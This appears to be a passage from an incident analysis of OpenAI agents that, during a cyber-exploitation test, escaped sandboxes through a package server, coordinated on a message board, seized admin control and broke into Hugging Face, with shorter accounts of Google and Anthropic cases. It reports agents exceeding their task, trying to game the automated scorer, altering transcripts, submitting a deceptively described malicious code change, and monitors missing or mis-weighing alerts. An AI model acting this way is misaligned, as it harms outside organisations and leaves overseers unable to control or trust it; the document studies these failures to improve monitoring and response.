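The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best-documented case of agents adapting to restrictions. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server, which they used to communicate with each other and reach the internet.

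The main account is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026. On the same day, the research organisation METR published an investigation conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research. The table lists when each event happened, when somebody noticed it, and when the public learned of it.

| Event | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When it became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
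| Agents in training runs leave messages for each other and reach the internet | 12 to 26 May | An internal OpenAI team, around 26 May | 5 August |
| Agents gain administrator control of the package server | From 26 June | A monitoring tool flags related activity on 27 June, and responders find the full compromise on 5 July | By 26 August |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July, and OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
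| Agents take control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool, the same day | By 29 July |

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had first described the message board in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. OpenAI (2026) mentioned the models' actions inside its own network in a 29 July update to the page where it had first disclosed the incident.

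On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, system sensors raised an alert for port sweeps, in which a program checks many machines for services it can contact. Responders traced the sweeps to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents in a hacking test are expected to probe software, which may have made the alert look less serious. If so, this was a practical case of the same-trace problem, since authorised and unauthorised probing can produce similar records.

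The second chance came on 5 July, after heavy agent activity brought down the package server. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a full compromise. They took the server offline, revoked credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet by a route the responders had not blocked.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that its incident response leaders didn't recognise the significance of the message board at the time. The existing sensors had already detected an administrator-level compromise. Better ones might have helped, but the larger failure was in deciding what the alerts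 meant and whether to keep the tests running.

Ordinary system records were enough to identify the culprit, without any understanding of the agents' motives. After an alert on 19 July about unusual use of internal accounts, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. It had also recorded the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account.

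In Help Net Security, Assaraf describes a smaller incident at Google. A configuration error gave a Gemini agent internet access during a cybersecurity test, and the agent entered three real systems before it recognised the mistake and stopped. Assaraf doesn't say when the incident happened, was discovered or was disclosed. He lists the missing controls as network isolation, a list of permitted targets, narrower credentials and an independent check before each action. All of these would have worked whether or not the agent recognised that the systems were real.

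Anthropic's incident took longer to become public. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three of the company's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The tests dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July.

In the Google case, the activity ended because the agent itself recognized the mistake. This is a good result, but a team can't rely on it, because one agent stopping doesn't show that another model would stop in the same situation.

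### What the agents' messages and reasoning added

Investigators used system events to establish who had broken into Hugging Face and what the intruders had reached. The events showed much less about why so many separate agents had joined in, so the investigators turned to the agents' messages and the reasoning the models had written while they worked.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. The next table shows the main evidence for each finding.

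| Finding | Main evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private code | System events |
| The attackers were OpenAI's agents | Credentials, a server name and an outside account that appeared in both companies' records |
| About 1,200 agents communicated, and about 700 took part in the attack | Messages and transcripts |
| Some agents assigned work to others | Messages |
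| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked | Messages and reasoning |
| They knew that the attack was outside their assigned task | Reasoning |
| They wanted to mislead the automated scorer, not people | Reasoning |
| Probing outside the task became more common during training | OpenAI's later review of reasoning |

The finding about the scorer shows how much the extra evidence can change an explanation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI's August report also describes agents looking for solutions online. METR, however, concluded that the agents were mostly interested in how the scorer worked. Many were already confident that their own tasks were impossible, so they looked for a general way to get a passing score.

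Either motive could have led an agent to search the same datasets and download the same files, so an analyst with only a list of connections and file names would have had little basis for telling which motive the agent had. The motive matters for prevention because removing answers from public datasets would help against the first but do little about the second.

The messages are a special case because they were stored on a server, and a complete system record could have included them. Their meaning was still hard to extract because the main board contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of larger files. A kernel sensor could have recorded that an agent contacted the package server thousands of times, but installing large software packages can also cause many such requests.

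METR's coverage was good for the period it examined. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript behind each one, and estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, its investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and didn't cover the earlier training incidents. It also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions.

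METR also found that agents had altered some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations it found were small experiments, but it couldn't rule out other changes. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements are hard to reconcile, which is a good reason to keep an independent record that agents can't reach.

There was also too much text for the investigators to read in their six days at OpenAI, so they had to leave most of it to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second model would have to make this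 kind of judgement to catch a semantic attack.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents involved. METR found no sign that the model lied in its analysis but isn't confident that METR would have noticed, so the conclusions about motive are less certain than the basic facts of the break-in. Written reasoning is also only indirect evidence of motive, because a model may leave out something that influenced its choice.

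Since the incident, OpenAI has extended its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to more of its training and testing. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI improved its detection of such behaviour after studying this incident, so the incident is an easy test of the system. Detecting one known case also doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise on ordinary work.

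Most companies that buy access to a model have less evidence than OpenAI did, because the provider may not show them the model's full reasoning. This reasoning may also become less useful to providers, since OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its later model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

One part of OpenAI's new procedure doesn't depend on reasoning. When a severe alert reaches the people on call, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Uncertainty about what an agent is doing is now a reason to stop it, whereas in June the tests continued. A team that has only kernel and gateway records can adopt the same rule for its most serious alerts if it can pause an agent without losing important work.
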